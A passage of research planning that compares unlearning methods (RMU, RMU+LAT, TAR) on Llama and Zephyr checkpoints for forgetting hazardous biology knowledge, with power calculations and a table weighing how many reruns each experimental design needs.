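LLM-GAT has a model for every entry in the Llama column, all meant to forget only biology. For Zephyr, the *WMDP Unlearning* collection from LLM-LAT, the account of Sheshadri and colleagues, includes an RMU+LAT model whose name lists both biology and cybersecurity. The CAIS model was also meant to forget both. Because the two columns have different forget sets, a researcher should compare methods within each column.

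A TAR run on Zephyr may not be worth the compute, even though it is the obvious run to add. TAR takes a lot of compute to train, and LLM-GAT's best TAR checkpoint could barely produce coherent text. The researcher should first download TAR-v2, the Lapis Labs model, and test the text it generates. If TAR-v2 is also too damaged to use, a TAR run on Zephyr would probably produce another unusable checkpoint.

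New runs of RMU and RMU+LAT are a better use of money. On Llama, biology accuracy after tampering was seven points higher for RMU+LAT than for RMU, with one run of each. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the gap between two methods with $n$ runs each is

$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Nobody has measured $\sigma$, the standard deviation between runs, for these methods. If it is 3 points, the standard error of the gap between two methods is 4.2 points with one run each and 2.4 with three, so three runs each would make a gap of seven points fairly convincing. Testing whether the gap differs between the two bases takes more data because it involves four averages. With three runs of each method on each base, the standard error of that difference is 3.5 points, so only a difference of about seven points or more would stand out.

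All the new runs should use the same forget and retain texts, with an equal search for settings in each cell. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) offers a suitable selection rule, which is to match the methods on forgetting as closely as possible and then compare them on everything else. The researcher could pick the setting in each cell that brings biology accuracy closest to 30%. This would remove a weakness of the LLM-GAT comparison, in which RMU+LAT had forgotten less than RMU before the recovery tests. To avoid the selection problem in Open-MMUnlearning, the researcher should choose settings on half of the biology questions and report results on the other half.

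The new RMU runs would also help interpret the downloaded checkpoints. If the forgetting, utility and recovery scores of LLM-GAT's RMU checkpoint fall within the spread of the new Llama runs, it can reasonably serve as another example of the method. If they fall well outside, its recipe probably matters, and the researcher should report it separately. The same check is rougher for the CAIS checkpoint because its forget set is larger.

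The table shows what each version of the design would support. The number of new runs is based on trying nine settings in each rerun cell, then doing three runs with new seeds at the chosen setting.

| Version | New runs | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads only | 0 | the order of particular checkpoints on each base, with no result for TAR on Zephyr |
| Downloads plus one TAR run on Zephyr | 1 | whether six particular checkpoints have the same order on both bases, though recipes could explain any difference |
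| RMU and RMU+LAT rerun on both bases | 48 | whether RMU+LAT resists relearning better than RMU on these two models, with TAR only as a downloaded example |
| All three methods rerun on both bases | 72 | the order of the three methods on these two models, under this protocol |

The 48-run version gives the most information for its compute unless TAR-v2 turns out to produce well-written text. Going from 48 runs to 72 adds 24 runs of TAR, which takes far more compute than either of the other two methods. Adding a base from another family, such as Qwen2.5-7B, would take 24 more runs of RMU and RMU+LAT, and would cut the chance that two equally good methods keep the same order on every base from a half to a quarter.
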